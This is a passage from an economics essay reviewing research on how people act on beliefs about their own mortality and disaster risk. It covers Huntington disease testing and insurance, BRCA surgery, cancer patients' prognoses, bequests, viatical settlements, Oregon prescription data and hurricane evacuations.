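To explain both the hopeful answers and the refusal to test, Oster and colleagues adapted a model by the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker. In the model, people enjoy looking forward to a good future as well as living it. Until they take the test, they can adopt whatever belief suits them best, but they must then act on it. Once they take the test, they have to believe the result. The choice of belief need not be conscious, since a person can maintain a belief by not dwelling on a twitch in her hand.

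Suppose a woman has a 50% risk of illness. Being healthy after planning for a healthy life is worth 1 to her, and being ill after planning for illness is worth 0. Planning for the wrong future lowers either value by 0.9. While she waits to find out, she also enjoys 0.8 times the value of the future she expects.

| What she does | Looking forward | How life turns out, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
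| Stays untested and assumes she is healthy | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Stays untested and admits to a 50% risk | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Takes the test | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

If she assumes she is healthy, she looks forward to a life worth 1. Half the time she is right, and half the time she falls ill with the wrong plans and ends up at −0.9, so the average outcome is 0.05. The test would spare her the wrong plans, but half the time it would also end the pleasant expectation. Counting both the outcome and the anticipation, testing is worth 0.05 more than not testing, so a small cost or some nervousness about the clinic is enough to keep her away. If the weight on anticipation were 0.95 instead of 0.8, staying untested would be worth 1.00 and testing 0.975, so she would refuse even a free test.

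In general, a person who would otherwise act as if she were healthy gains from the test

p × (L − δ) − C

where p is her real risk, L is the loss from planning for the wrong future, δ (delta) is the weight on looking forward and C is the cost of the test. The gain increases with p as long as L is larger than δ, which fits the finding that people with stronger signs were more likely to test. It also takes a high risk to make her plan for illness without a test. With the values in the table she goes on living as a healthy person until her real risk reaches 92%.

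Oster and colleagues fitted the model to the PHAROS data and estimated that the loss from making the wrong plans was about 180 times the cost of the test. They also estimated that only about one person in ten would have taken the test even if it had been free. They conclude that people who refuse it are not making a mistake, and that forcing them to take it would make them worse off.

The model explains people's stated beliefs less well. It predicts that anyone who acts as if she is healthy will believe her risk is zero, because once she has decided to live that way, admitting any risk only makes the waiting worse. PHAROS participants reported risks of 40% to 50%. Oster and colleagues suggest that people find it awkward to state a number far from the truth, or that they use any answer under 50% to mean "I don't have it". Either explanation could be right, but both discount the stated beliefs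 that the model was partly meant to explain.

They also consider a rival model of wishful thinking by Guy Mayraz, in which optimism divides the odds of bad news by a fixed factor. This allows beliefs between zero and the truth, but no single factor fits the answers people gave. A factor of 1.5 turns a real risk of 50% into a belief of 40%, which is about right for people with slight signs. But it turns a real risk of 99% into a belief of 98.5%, and people at that risk said 52%. Producing 52% would require a factor of about 90, and then people at 50% would believe their risk was 1%. A simpler reading is that most participants kept repeating roughly the odds they had grown up with, which neither model describes.

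People also may not believe a test result. Two years after Thornton's participants in Malawi learned that they had HIV, about 70% of them said the likelihood that they had it was low or zero. Some may have been hiding the truth from the interviewer, and some may never have trusted the test.

### Whether a threshold would explain the same facts

People at risk could also behave like non-carriers without fooling themselves. Marrying, having a child and retiring are yes-or-no choices, so the threshold rule applies. A person should live as a carrier only if her risk exceeds the loss from planning needlessly for illness, divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from wrongly planning for health. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%, and most people in PHAROS who had no signs were right to behave like non-carriers.

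The behaviour of people with a 90% risk is harder to explain this way. They would be right to carry on as before only if planning needlessly for illness were nine times as bad as being caught unprepared. Oster and colleagues doubted this and asked 300 members of the public whether they would rather marry, have children or retire too early or too late. The answers divided almost evenly, with 55% preferring to marry too late, 57% to have children too late and 50% to retire too late. But respondents said only which error they preferred, not how much worse the other was, and they were not living with the threat of Huntington disease.

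The ninefold figure also assumes that participants knew their real risk. Their stated beliefs imply a much smaller ratio. Among people with near-certain signs, those who did not answer zero must have put their risk at about 58% on average. If people planned for illness only once they put their risk above 70%, many of this group would act like non-carriers. That threshold requires planning needlessly for illness to be only 2.3 times as bad as failing to plan for an illness that comes. This seems plausible for retirement, because someone who stops work at 45 and stays healthy until 80 has made a very expensive mistake.

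A threshold for big decisions can explain most of the behaviour in PHAROS if people really held the mistaken beliefs they reported, but it can't explain why so few took the test. A planner who would change her life after bad news should want a cheap, conclusive test unless she also dreads the news. The best explanation probably combines the threshold with Oster and colleagues' idea that people protect a hopeful outlook.

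### Insurance, where a small risk is enough

If untested people really believed that their risk was zero, they would have no special reason to buy long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing homes and help at home. Insurers did not ask applicants about genetic risk or family history, so a person at risk paid the same premium as anyone else. Oster, Shoulson and colleagues calculated in *Genetic Adverse Selection* (2009), an earlier paper on the PHAROS participants, that a typical buyer gets back 82 cents per dollar of premiums. A 40-year-old with a 50% risk of Huntington disease gets back $2.40, and a known carrier almost $4. On those figures, the policy pays for itself once the risk is above about 6%.

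About 10% of the general population had such insurance, compared with 25% of untested people at risk and 49% of people who knew they were carriers. The difference between the general population and the untested group is too large to be consistent with untested people believing their risk was zero. Some people who married or retired as if they were healthy still hedged by insuring against the illness.

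The figures for people who had taken the test come from only 71 yearly records from carriers and 32 from non-carriers. Of the non-carriers, 19% had insurance, almost twice the general rate, even though they knew they were safe. Some may have kept a policy they bought before the test, and people who have watched a parent need years of care may value insurance whatever their own risk. The same reasons may explain part of the 25% rate of insurance among the untested.

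Even so, the response was clearly weaker than the risk warranted. The odds were so favourable that nearly everyone at risk who could afford the premiums should have bought a policy, but three quarters of those at risk had not, and neither had half of the known carriers. Some of them may have expected Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, to pay for their care.

### What people did once they knew

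Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2012), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, studied people who had learned their status early enough to change their education. The participants came from COHORT, a separate study of Huntington families. Among people who took the test before 30 and had no symptoms, 36% of carriers finished college, compared with 66% of non-carriers. Both groups were equally likely to have finished high school, which they did before taking the test. Schooling also did not differ significantly between carriers and non-carriers who took the test between 35 and 45, when the result came too late to affect their education.

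The younger group had only 114 carriers and 36 non-carriers, so Oster and colleagues also compared people by the age at which symptoms appeared. Those who first noticed symptoms between the ages of 17 and 24 were 33 percentage points less likely to complete college than those who had no symptoms by 30. Those whose symptoms began between 25 and 30 were just as likely to start college but 14 points less likely to complete it. Illness could have forced some of them to drop out, although scores on tests of mental ability hardly fell in the first years of symptoms. People with early symptoms were also much less likely to train for a promotion, but no less likely to do the training their job required.

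The comparison by symptoms gives an estimated elasticity of 0.40, meaning that a 10% cut in expected healthy years lowers the rate of finishing college by about 4%. The comparison by test result gives 0.89. People who seek out a test may be readier to act on the result, so the lower figure probably applies better to everyone else.

The elasticity is moderate, but carriers did not necessarily respond too little. The authors calculate that a college degree is worth about 330,000 dollars in extra earnings to a 25-year-old without the gene, and about 267,000 dollars to a carrier whose symptoms come fairly late. These figures ignore tuition and time spent studying. The financial reward fell by about a fifth, while the share of test-takers who finished college fell by almost half. Money may be the wrong measure, because a carrier aged 25 can expect only about twenty more healthy years and may not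 want to spend several of them in college. Yet about one in ten of the people with the earliest symptoms still completed a degree, though it could hardly repay them in earnings, so some people must value studying for its own sake.

Untested people got about as much schooling as the carriers who tested young, although the PHAROS evidence would lead one to expect them to resemble the non-carriers. Oster and colleagues attribute this to differences in who gets tested. People who tested after 35 had more schooling than the untested, whatever their result, so carriers who tested young would probably also have had more if they had not learned theirs. This explanation is reasonable, but it leaves PHAROS as the main evidence that untested people act as if they were healthy.

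Expecting to die early also gave people less reason to look after their health. Among people who had ever smoked, 62.5% of carriers still smoked, compared with 34.5% of non-carriers. Quitting at 40 lowers the chance of dying from smoking by 7.5 percentage points for someone who would otherwise live to 70, but by less than one point for someone who will die at 50 anyway. Many of the carriers who still smoked were therefore probably acting on their test result rather than ignoring the danger to their health.

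### Risks that are smaller, or that people can reduce

Most genetic tests show whether a person's risk of a disease is higher or lower, not whether they will get it. The best-studied example is APOE, a gene whose e4 variant raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. In the REVEAL trials, American researchers told close relatives of Alzheimer's patients which variants they carried and then followed them for up to a year. *Genetic Testing For Alzheimer's And Long-Term Care Insurance* (Taylor, Cook-Deegan and colleagues, 2010) reports that in the second trial, 23.7% of people with an e4 variant had increased their long-term care insurance or planned to, compared with 8.7% of people with two copies of e3, the most common combination.

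This looks like a strong reaction to modest news. In a separate survey of older people in North Carolina, 12.7% of e4 carriers entered a nursing home over ten years, compared with 10.1% of people with two copies of e3. But the REVEAL figure mixes purchases with intentions, and many of those intentions may never have been carried out. Among people with the protective e2 variant, 14.9% also changed their insurance cover or planned to, so bad news does not explain all of the changes. The analysis included only 253 people, all of them volunteers with a family history of Alzheimer's disease. Later work has not broadened the evidence much. A review, *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer’s disease biomarkers*, found 14 studies, all American and 11 based on REVEAL.

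People's daily habits hardly change when they learn their genetic risk of disease. *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* (Hollands, French and colleagues, 2016) pooled 18 trials in which one group received an estimate of their risk based on their DNA. The trials covered diseases such as lung cancer, diabetes and heart disease, and one concerned Alzheimer's. The review excluded Huntington disease because nothing people do can reduce that risk. Smokers who learned their genetic risk were no more likely to quit than other smokers, and people who learned theirs did not exercise more. Their diets improved very slightly, with borderline statistical significance. Learning that one had the risky variant had no clearer effect than learning that one did not.

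Most of these trials were of low quality, and some lasted only weeks. Their estimates allow for small effects, but large ones look unlikely. Law, Sultan and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing the communication of genetic risk for cardiometabolic diseases*, describe the results of earlier reviews on heart disease and diabetes as mixed. Smokers already know that smoking is dangerous, so a somewhat higher risk estimate gives them little new reason to stop, and it doesn't make stopping any easier.

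Women with a harmful BRCA1 or BRCA2 variant have about a 70% chance of breast cancer by age 80. Their chance of ovarian cancer is 44% with BRCA1 and 17% with BRCA2. Unlike carriers of the Huntington gene, they can reduce their risk with surgery. In a Danish study of 3,067 carriers, *Time trends, uptake, and oncological effects of risk-reducing surgeries*, removing both breasts cut the rate of breast cancer by 94%. Guidelines generally advise carriers to have their ovaries removed by about age 40, and treat breast removal as an option to discuss.

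Metcalfe, Eisen and colleagues (2019), in *International trends in the uptake of cancer risk reduction strategies in women*, followed 6,223 carriers in ten countries for an average of seven and a half years. Of all carriers, 65% had their ovaries removed. Of those who had not had breast cancer, 28% had both breasts removed. These choices show that a genetic result can lead people to take drastic action when the danger is large and the remedy works. According to *Counselling Framework for Germline BRCA1/2 and PALB2 Carriers Considering Risk-Reducing Mastectomy*, most women who choose breast removal have it within two or three years of the test, unless they are under 30.

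Women who seek a genetic test are probably readier to act on the result than women who learn it unexpectedly. *Precise, Genotype-First Breast Cancer Prevention* reports that fewer Estonians whose variants were found through a national biobank chose surgery than expected. In an earlier group from the same biobank, 31% of carriers had their ovaries removed and none had their breasts removed. The paper mentions the short follow-up, local customs and poor access to breast reconstruction as possible reasons, but does not test them.

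In Huntington families and among BRCA carriers, definite news of a large risk changed decisions that people had to make anyway, such as whether to finish a degree, and decisions about whether to use an effective remedy. News of a slightly raised risk did little to change daily habits. Even after a definite result, what people do still depends a good deal on their circumstances. *Breast Cancer Genetic Services in a South African Setting* describes a clinic where MRI scans are hard to get. There, 53% of eligible relatives with a harmful variant had their breasts removed, but only 15% of eligible women without breast cancer had their ovaries removed.

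Metcalfe and colleagues found that half of the American carriers who had not had breast cancer had both breasts removed, compared with 4.5% of the Polish ones. The Polish women had the same sort of test result and faced a similar risk, and about three quarters of those who kept their breasts had MRI scans. Doctors' attitudes to the operation differ between countries, which may explain much of the gap. The low rate of surgery in Poland does not show that the women there doubted their test results.

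## After a terminal diagnosis

Carriers of the Huntington gene usually have years to arrange their lives around the news. People with advanced cancer may have only months, and their doctors can't tell them exactly how many. Many patients also misjudge their prospects at first, which affects the treatment they choose.

### What patients believe about their prospects

Weeks, Cook and colleagues (1998), in *Relationship Between Cancer Patients' Predictions of Prognosis and Their Treatment Preferences*, studied 917 people in American hospitals with advanced lung or colon cancer. Patients and their doctors separately estimated the patient's chance of living another six months. The doctors were fairly accurate and the patients too hopeful. Patients who were confident of living six months had 2.6 times the odds of preferring life-prolonging treatment to comfort care, compared with patients who saw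 at least a 10% chance of dying within that time. Patients who wanted life-prolonging treatment also received more aggressive treatment but, allowing for how ill they were, were no more likely to be alive six months later. These patients acted on their beliefs about how long they would live, even though those beliefs were too hopeful.

For *Patients’ Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer* (2012), Weeks, Catalano and colleagues interviewed 1,193 people who had chosen chemotherapy for lung or colorectal cancer that had spread. At the time, chemotherapy could lengthen such patients' lives by weeks or months but could not cure them. Interviewers asked patients how likely they had thought a cure was after talking with their doctors. Only 31% of the lung cancer patients and 19% of the colorectal cancer patients said "not at all likely". The rest thought a cure at least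 a little likely, did not know or would not say.

A small mistake about the chance of a cure can change which treatment a patient chooses. Weeks and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients with advanced cancer would accept toxic treatment for a 1% chance of a cure, but not for a substantially longer life without one. Under the threshold rule, these patients' threshold for a cure is around 1%, so a patient who thinks a cure is "a little likely" may choose differently from one who knows it is impossible.

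The share of patients who misjudge their prospects depends heavily on the question asked. In *Clinicians’ and Advanced Cancer Patients’ Estimates of Treatment Efficacy and Toxicity*, a study of several Spanish hospitals, 74% of patients with advanced cancer had an inaccurate view of whether treatment could cure them. In *Feasibility of Patient- and Caregiver-Reported Outcome Measures in Incurable Cancer*, only 17% of patients thought their cancer would probably be "cured completely". A patient who gives herself a 5% chance of a cure would count as mistaken in Weeks and colleagues' survey but realistic if asked whether she would probably be "cured completely". The 69% and 81% of patients who did not rule out a cure therefore include many with only a faint hope.

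Some patients may never have heard the bad news plainly. Weeks and colleagues had no recordings of what the doctors said, but they found that patients who rated their doctors' communication highest were more likely to be wrong about whether they could be cured. Among lung cancer patients, 74% of those who gave a perfect score failed to rule out a cure, compared with 61% of those who gave the lowest scores. Patients may prefer doctors who soften the news, or hopeful people may give higher ratings. Some patients may also have understood the news and still given the interviewer a hopeful answer.

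Doctors' views have since changed. Subramaniam, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Curability of metastatic cancer*, surveyed 126 cancer doctors, most of them in Australia and New Zealand, and 82% thought that some patients whose cancer has spread can be cured. Their median estimate of the chance of a cure was 13% for lung cancer, 16% for colorectal cancer and 32% for melanoma. While 83% thought a cure was a realistic possibility with immunotherapy, which helps the immune system attack the cancer, only 44% said they would tell patients so. A patient who today gives herself a small chance of a cure may therefore agree with her doctor, even if the doctor has never said so. The survey was small and open to any cancer doctor who chose to answer, so the percentages are rough.

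Patients' beliefs do not steadily become more accurate as death approaches. For *Prognostic awareness and its association with health outcomes in the last year of life* (2022), Ozdemir, Chaudhry and colleagues interviewed 176 people with advanced cancer in Singapore twice, about nine months apart. The second interview was on average seven months before death. The share who knew that their treatment would not cure them rose only from 39% to 46%, and about a third were unsure both times. Of the 69 patients who had answered correctly at first, 22 were unsure or wrong at the second interview, although they had been told and had apparently believed it for a while.

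Patients may have a reason not to keep believing that they cannot be cured. In the same study, those who knew this at both interviews scored about four points higher for depression, on a 21-point scale, than those who were mistaken both times. This fits Oster and colleagues' idea that people at risk of Huntington disease protect a hopeful outlook because they enjoy it, although depressed patients may find bad news easier to believe. *Characteristics of patients with advanced cancer preferring not to know prognosis*, a survey of 524 Dutch patients, found that between 25% and 31% preferred not to hear how long they were likely to live or their chance of dying within a given number of years.

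Attempts to correct patients' beliefs have had little success. Dong, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Prognostic understanding interventions in patients with advanced cancer*, reviewed 13 studies in which doctors, nurses or social workers tried to improve patients' understanding, for example with booklets, videos or longer conversations. In eight, patients' overall understanding did not improve. In one of the better trials, with 207 colorectal cancer patients, those given a guide with an audio recording to take home improved their understanding more than the control group did. In another, patients who received early palliative care, which treats symptoms and distress alongside the cancer, had a more accurate view of their prognosis but no better idea of what their cancer treatment was for. Ten of the 13 studies had a high risk of bias, so even the successes are uncertain.

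Patients' expectations may also affect whether they use hospice care, which focuses on comfort near the end of life. Loh, Seplaki and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Prognostic Understanding With Health Care Use Among Older Adults*, studied 541 Americans aged 70 or over with incurable cancer. About 41% of the patients expected to live more than five years, while doctors expected this of only 10%. Over the next six months, these hopeful patients had 70% lower odds of using hospice than the others, after adjusting for age, type of cancer and general health. Some of them were probably less ill in ways the study didn't measure, so their beliefs may explain only part of the difference. Expecting a cure had a weaker link to hospice use, which could be due to chance. How long patients expect to live may matter more for such decisions than whether they expect to recover.

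### Money, work and gifts

Under the life-cycle rule, a woman who learns that she probably has a year or two to live has a reason to spend her savings faster. But her savings also depend on her illness, which may stop her from working or leave her too tired to travel, and on how much she wants to leave to her family. A researcher who uses her spending as evidence of her beliefs has to separate these influences from the effect of expecting a shorter life.

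Norway is a good place to study how people's finances change after a terminal diagnosis, because official registers record diagnoses, incomes, wealth and family ties for the whole population. Researchers can't observe what a patient would have done if she had stayed well, so they compare patients with people who were similar beforehand but did not fall ill, or who received the same diagnosis some years later. The second group is often the better comparison, since people who get lung cancer at 62 probably have more in common with people who get it at 66 than with those who never do. If patients' and the comparison group's finances followed similar trends before the diagnosis and diverged after it, the diagnosis is the likely cause. The comparison doesn't show whether the change came from expecting a shorter life, from the illness itself or from the wish to leave money.

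Illness alone can stop people working. *The Economic Value of Eliminating Diseases* (2023), a register study by Kværner and colleagues, covers a range of diagnoses, including a slipped disc, which hurts but hardly shortens life. A slipped disc lowered participation in work by 10% among people with low long-term incomes and by 3% among people with high ones. People who do physical jobs probably find it harder to keep working with a bad back. Lung cancer had similarly severe effects whatever people's income. A cancer patient who gives up her job may therefore do so because she is too ill to work rather than because she expects to die sooner.

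Giving is the clearest sign that people act differently when they expect to die sooner. In *How large are bequest motives?*, Kværner followed the gifts and bequests of 700,000 people around the time they received bad news about their health. As their expected risk of death rose, they were more likely to give money to the next generation, and gave more. Parents who were richer or had more severe diagnoses gave more.

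Kværner found that parents' gifts to their children rose with the severity of the diagnosis, however much care the illness required. If parents were paying for care, their gifts should have been larger after diagnoses that leave people needing a lot of help at home. This suggests that parents gave because they expected to die and wanted their children to have the money.

Dutch evidence is similar. People who died of a terminal illness left less wealth than other people who died, according to Netspar's *Giving with a warm hand*, a summary of research on saving by older people. Medical bills can't explain much of the gap, because patients in the Netherlands pay less than 5% of medical costs themselves. People also tend to spend less on other things when they fall ill. The researchers conclude that patients gave the money away before they died. They inferred the gifts from the gap in wealth,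 so the evidence is less direct than Kværner's.

The wish to leave money can make a dying person's savings look like those of someone who expects to live. In the earlier pension example, a planner with a 10% chance of reaching retirement should save 9% of her income. That planner gets nothing from money she leaves behind. Suppose instead that her children receive it if she dies, and that she cares about their spending b times as much as about her own. The share she should save becomes

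share saved = v / (1 + v), where v = s + (1 − s) × b

and s is still her chance of reaching retirement. If b is one half, she should save 35%. If b is 1, she should save 50% whether she is sure to live or sure to die. A parent who leaves her savings alone after a terminal diagnosis may believe every word of it. (Somebody who expects her children to die too has no such reason to save, so the behaviour of cancer patients is a poor guide to what people expecting a general catastrophe should do.)

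*Inheritance is an important motive for saving*, an account of Kværner's research from the Norwegian School of Economics, reports that the effect of a change in life expectancy on saving and risk-taking depends largely on family structure and household wealth. A man with two years to live has little time to recover from a fall in the stock market. But if his wife will inherit his shares and expects to live for thirty years, her horizon is the one that matters, and he has little reason to sell.

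### Longer lives in Malawi

If people save and invest less when they expect to die early, they may do more of both when their prospects improve. Researchers could test this in Malawi after free antiretroviral drugs, which stop HIV from developing into AIDS, arrived in the 2000s. Baranov and Kohler did so in *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment*, the source of the results on saving and education spending mentioned earlier. They compared how behaviour changed over time in places that got the drugs sooner and places that got them later. Children also got more schooling where treatment was available.

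Baranov and Kohler point out that a longer life could in theory raise or lower saving. Someone who expects to live to 70 instead of 45 has more years of old age to pay for, but also more years in which to earn. Theory predicts more clearly that schooling will rise, because a longer life gives more time for an education to pay off.

Better health may explain some of the increase, but most adults in Malawi did not have HIV, and for them the main change was that they could expect to live longer. The American Economic Association says in a summary of the paper that the prospect of a longer life encouraged people to invest more.

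The Malawi experiment mentioned earlier corrected people's pessimism about survival without treating anyone. Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues (2024), in *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviours*, gave a randomly chosen group of people aged 45 and over information about population death rates. A year later, this group was less likely to have risky sex than people who had not received the information.

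In a 2020 version of the paper, Ciancio and colleagues attribute part of the increase in safer sex to what participants learned about other people. Participants now expected people with HIV to live longer, which meant that a new partner was more likely to have it. Their safer sex alone is therefore not good evidence that they expected to live longer themselves and had more to lose. A longer expected life more easily explains the increase in farm investment described earlier.

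The information also seems to have had lasting effects. *Mortality risk information and health-seeking behavior during an epidemic* followed up the same 2017 experiment and found that it affected health behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic, including whether people got vaccinated. The researchers think it helped that interviewers built trust and spent time explaining the information. Another reason might be that the news was good. People in Malawi had underestimated their chances of survival, so an accurate figure was a relief, whereas it disappoints cancer patients, who overestimate theirs.

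A very high perceived risk can also lead people to stop protecting themselves. *The Effect of HIV Infection Risk Beliefs on Risky Sexual Behaviors* describes another randomised experiment in rural Malawi, which gave people information about how easily HIV spreads. On average, a 10% rise in perceived risk reduced risky sex by only about 5%. The paper argues that people become fatalistic when they think the risk is very high and can't avoid every exposure. Suppose a woman can't avoid three risky encounters. If she thinks each carries a 25% chance of infection, a fourth raises her total risk from 58% to 68%, which is worth avoiding. If she thinks each carries a 90% chance, the first three already bring her risk to 99.9%, and a fourth adds almost nothing. She would take fewer precautions because she believes the danger is greater, so someone who is careless after a warning may still believe it.

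### People with AIDS who sold their life insurance

Before 1996, Americans diagnosed with AIDS usually expected to die within a few years, and their doctors agreed. Many had bills they could not pay and life insurance they no longer needed. In a new business called viatical settlements, investors bought these policies for cash at less than face value, took over the premiums and collected the full amount when the patient died, so they earned more if the patient died sooner.

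*The No Futures Market* (Harper's Magazine, 1992) reprinted offers that Life Partners had prepared for investors. One concerned a 42-year-old man with a badly damaged immune system whom the company expected to live for six to nine months. His life insurance policy would pay $190,500, and an investor could buy it for $165,735, or 87% of that. If the forecast was right, the investor would gain 15% in under a year.

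Prices for patients' life insurance policies fell as their prospects improved. *The Gay Men Who Have Lived for Years With Someone Waiting* (2018) describes a man named Scott who received 167,000 dollars for a 600,000-dollar policy, or 28%. His premiums were about 1,000 dollars a month. A buyer who paid those premiums and wanted a return of 15% a year would get it at that price if Scott lived about seven more years, or somewhat fewer if a broker took a commission. This is a revealed belief in Ramsey's sense, but the estimate depends mainly on the return the buyer is assumed to require.

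The sale is much weaker evidence of what the seller believed. Scott had no children to leave the money to, so he gained from selling even if he expected to live to 90. The longer a seller expected to live, the better the deal was for him, because he received cash straight away and stopped paying premiums. What a seller did with the cash is better evidence of his beliefs. Scott used his to start a local media company, which suggests that he expected, or at least hoped, to live for a while.

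Other sellers bought property, and some moved to Palm Springs, California, to die. In 1996, drug combinations that included the new protease inhibitors began to keep people with HIV alive. The activist Cleve Jones later called one gay neighbourhood of Palm Springs "the town that viatical settlements built" and joked that its residents were now redecorating. People who had bought a house still had it, but those who had given up a career and spent the money on a last few good years faced decades without either.

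A consistent planner would have kept some of the money. Suppose a man received 150,000 dollars in 1994 and thought he had a 90% chance of dying within two years. If he had no other income, the same arithmetic as in the pension example implies that he should have set aside about 14,000 dollars in case he lived, or 36,000 dollars if he strongly preferred a steady standard of living. Spending all of it made sense only if he was certain to die within the two years or could count on public support. His prognosis was reasonable at the time, but new drugs made it wrong.

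Some sellers did not know how to hedge. In *Let the Seller Beware*, from POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, a man named Mitchell regrets selling his policy. His financial planner spent about five minutes on the options, did not tell him that he could get part of the benefit early from the insurer, and did not suggest selling only part of the policy. Either choice would have given him money to spend while leaving something for his heirs.

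Investors who had relied on the same forecasts also lost money. In an example from the Los Angeles Times (2000), someone who pays $10,000 for a $12,000 policy earns at least 20% if the patient dies within a year, but the annual return falls to 4% if the patient lives for four more years. Pauline Grissom and her husband had invested $52,000 in 1996, after the seller told them that the patients were all on their deathbeds.

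Brokers adjusted much faster than small investors. The Roanoke Times reported in July 1996, months after the new drugs arrived, that companies might pay less for policies and favour sicker patients to protect their returns. Companies could change the price of the next policy, but a patient who had already sold his policy and spent the proceeds could not adjust in the same way.

### Prescriptions that people never use

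Oregon allows doctors to prescribe a lethal dose of drugs to adults who are expected to die within six months, and patients decide whether and when to take it. People who ask for the prescription have accepted a terminal prognosis and made a concrete plan, but many do not carry it out.

According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026), 637 people received a prescription for lethal drugs in 2025. By late January 2026, 358 (56%) had died from taking the drugs, and 100 (16%) had died of other causes without taking them. The state did not yet know whether the other 179 had taken them, and 99 of those may still have been alive. So the share of the 2025 group who never take the drugs is between 16% and 44%. Since the law was passed in 1997, 5,520 people have received prescriptions, and 3,691 (67%) are known to have taken the drugs.

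Some people who do not take the drugs probably die before they can. In 2025, 30% of recipients were exempt from the usual waiting period because their doctors expected them to die within 15 days of asking. Others may become too ill to swallow, or change their minds. The state's figures do not include the reasons.

But many people may never have intended to take the drugs unless things became bad enough. Among those who took them in 2025, 89% had been concerned about losing their autonomy and 37% about pain. Having the drugs gives a patient some control over how she dies, even if she never takes them. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that her last weeks will become unbearable. She has good reason to get the prescription now, while she is well enough to ask for it, and to use it only if that happens. If her last weeks are bearable and she never takes the drugs, she has still acted on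 her beliefs.

Some people wait a long time before deciding. Of the 400 people who died from taking the drugs in 2025, 42 had received their prescriptions in earlier years. The longest gap between first request and death was 2,529 days, almost seven years, for a patient whose doctors had expected death within six months.

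## Disaster forecasts: from warning to leaving home

A hurricane forecast gives millions of people much the same news at once, and everyone knows within about a week how it turned out, whereas a doctor's prognosis concerns one patient and may take years to prove right or wrong. Researchers can interview the same households before and after the storm, and can now also use phone location records to see who left.

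When Hurricane Irma struck Florida in September 2017, the response went through all four steps in a few days. Forecasters published the storm's likely path and strength, and county officials used the forecast to issue evacuation orders, mainly for areas that a storm surge (seawater pushed ashore by the wind) could flood. According to PreventionWeb, researchers surveyed more than 1,600 Floridians in the 60 hours before landfall and again four to six weeks later. In their first analysis, the best predictor of who left was how much danger people thought they were in. Some people's view of their own risk did not match emergency agencies' view of which areas were most dangerous, so the message had gone wrong before they made a plan.

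*Constructing Evacuation Evolution Patterns and Decisions Using Mobile Device Location Data* (2021) traced about a million phones whose owners lived in Florida. Of the owners under a mandatory order, 58% left home, compared with 34% of those under a voluntary order and 33% of those under no order. Whether someone left is therefore not a reliable sign of what they had been told. A telephone poll taken a month after the storm gave almost the same figures, so people seem to have reported their behaviour honestly.

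### Plans and departures

Two years before Hurricane Lili threatened the Gulf Coast in 2002, Kang, Lindell and Prater asked coastal households how they would evacuate. *Hurricane Evacuation Expectations and Actual Behavior in Hurricane Lili* (2007) compared the answers with what people did. Respondents had correctly predicted where they would get their information, how they would travel, how many cars they would take and what kind of place they would stay in. Their predictions of how long they would take to get ready were less accurate. So people can describe an evacuation fairly well in advance, but this is easier than predicting whether they will go.

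Whitehead (2003), in *Environmental Risk and Averting Behavior*, compared what people said they would do in a hurricane with what they later did. In January 1999, a few months after Hurricane Bonnie, his team asked 1,029 households on the North Carolina coast whether they would leave home for a hypothetical hurricane of a randomly chosen category, from 1 (minimal) to 5 (catastrophic). About 25% said they would leave for a category 1 or 2, 33% for a category 3, 50% for a category 4 and 70% for a category 5. Hurricanes Dennis and Floyd arrived that August and September, and in early 2000 the team got complete answers from 490 of the same people about what they had done.

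Whitehead used people's earlier answers and facts such as whether they lived in a mobile home to predict how many would leave. He predicted 22% for Dennis, a category 1 storm, and 14% left. Floyd approached as a category 4 and weakened to a category 3. Whitehead predicted about 48% for a category 4 and 31% for a category 3, and 34% left. People were somewhat more likely to say they would leave than to do so. When he corrected for this using what the households had done during Bonnie, the error for Dennis shrank to one or two percentage points.

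This is a good result for stated intentions, with some reservations. Whitehead concedes that he already knew how many people had left when he chose his corrections. His respondents had also just lived through an evacuation, which must have helped them predict what they would do in the next one. He also compared averages, which can match even when individuals don't do what they said. If a third of households say they will leave and a third do leave, some of those who said they would go may have stayed while others left instead.

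Forecasts based on people's intentions can also be far off. In 1997, Ruch and Schumann predicted that 89% of people in part of Texas would evacuate, but only 29% left when Hurricane Bret struck in 1999. People may not have abandoned their plans, since the storm they imagined may have been worse than the one that came. Many households also lack a plan. In Whitehead's survey after Bonnie, only 46% had worked out what they would do in an evacuation.

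### What makes people leave

Huang, Lindell and Prater (2016) pooled 38 studies of real hurricanes and 11 of imagined ones in *Who Leaves and Who Stays*. People were consistently more likely to leave if they had received an official warning, lived in a mobile home or a high-risk area, saw the weather worsening or other people leaving, or expected the storm to do them serious harm. Demographic factors such as age and income had weaker effects.

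Studies of real and imagined storms gave similar results for 10 of the 17 influences on evacuation that Huang and colleagues could compare, but official warnings and the strength of the storm seem to be exceptions. In pooled figures, the correlation between getting an official warning and leaving is about 0.36 for real hurricanes and 0.15 for imagined ones. (If half of all households get a warning and half leave, a correlation of 0.36 means that 68% of the warned households leave and 32% of the others.) The correlation between the storm's strength and leaving is 0.07 for real storms and 0.31 for imagined ones. People may think about the category number when answering a survey, but look to officials and neighbours in a real storm. But people interviewed after one hurricane all faced the same storm, so its strength was less able to explain why some left and others didn't.

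*The Cost of Hurricane Evacuations* (Gellman, Hennighausen and colleagues, 2024) also finds a difference between mandatory and voluntary orders, using phone records from eight southern states that cover twelve hurricanes between 2018 and 2023. People responded to mandatory orders, but the study detected no response to voluntary orders or to National Weather Service alerts. A mandatory order may convince people that the danger is real, but it may also make leaving easier, for example because employers close. A strong response to mandatory orders therefore does not prove that the orders changed anyone's beliefs.

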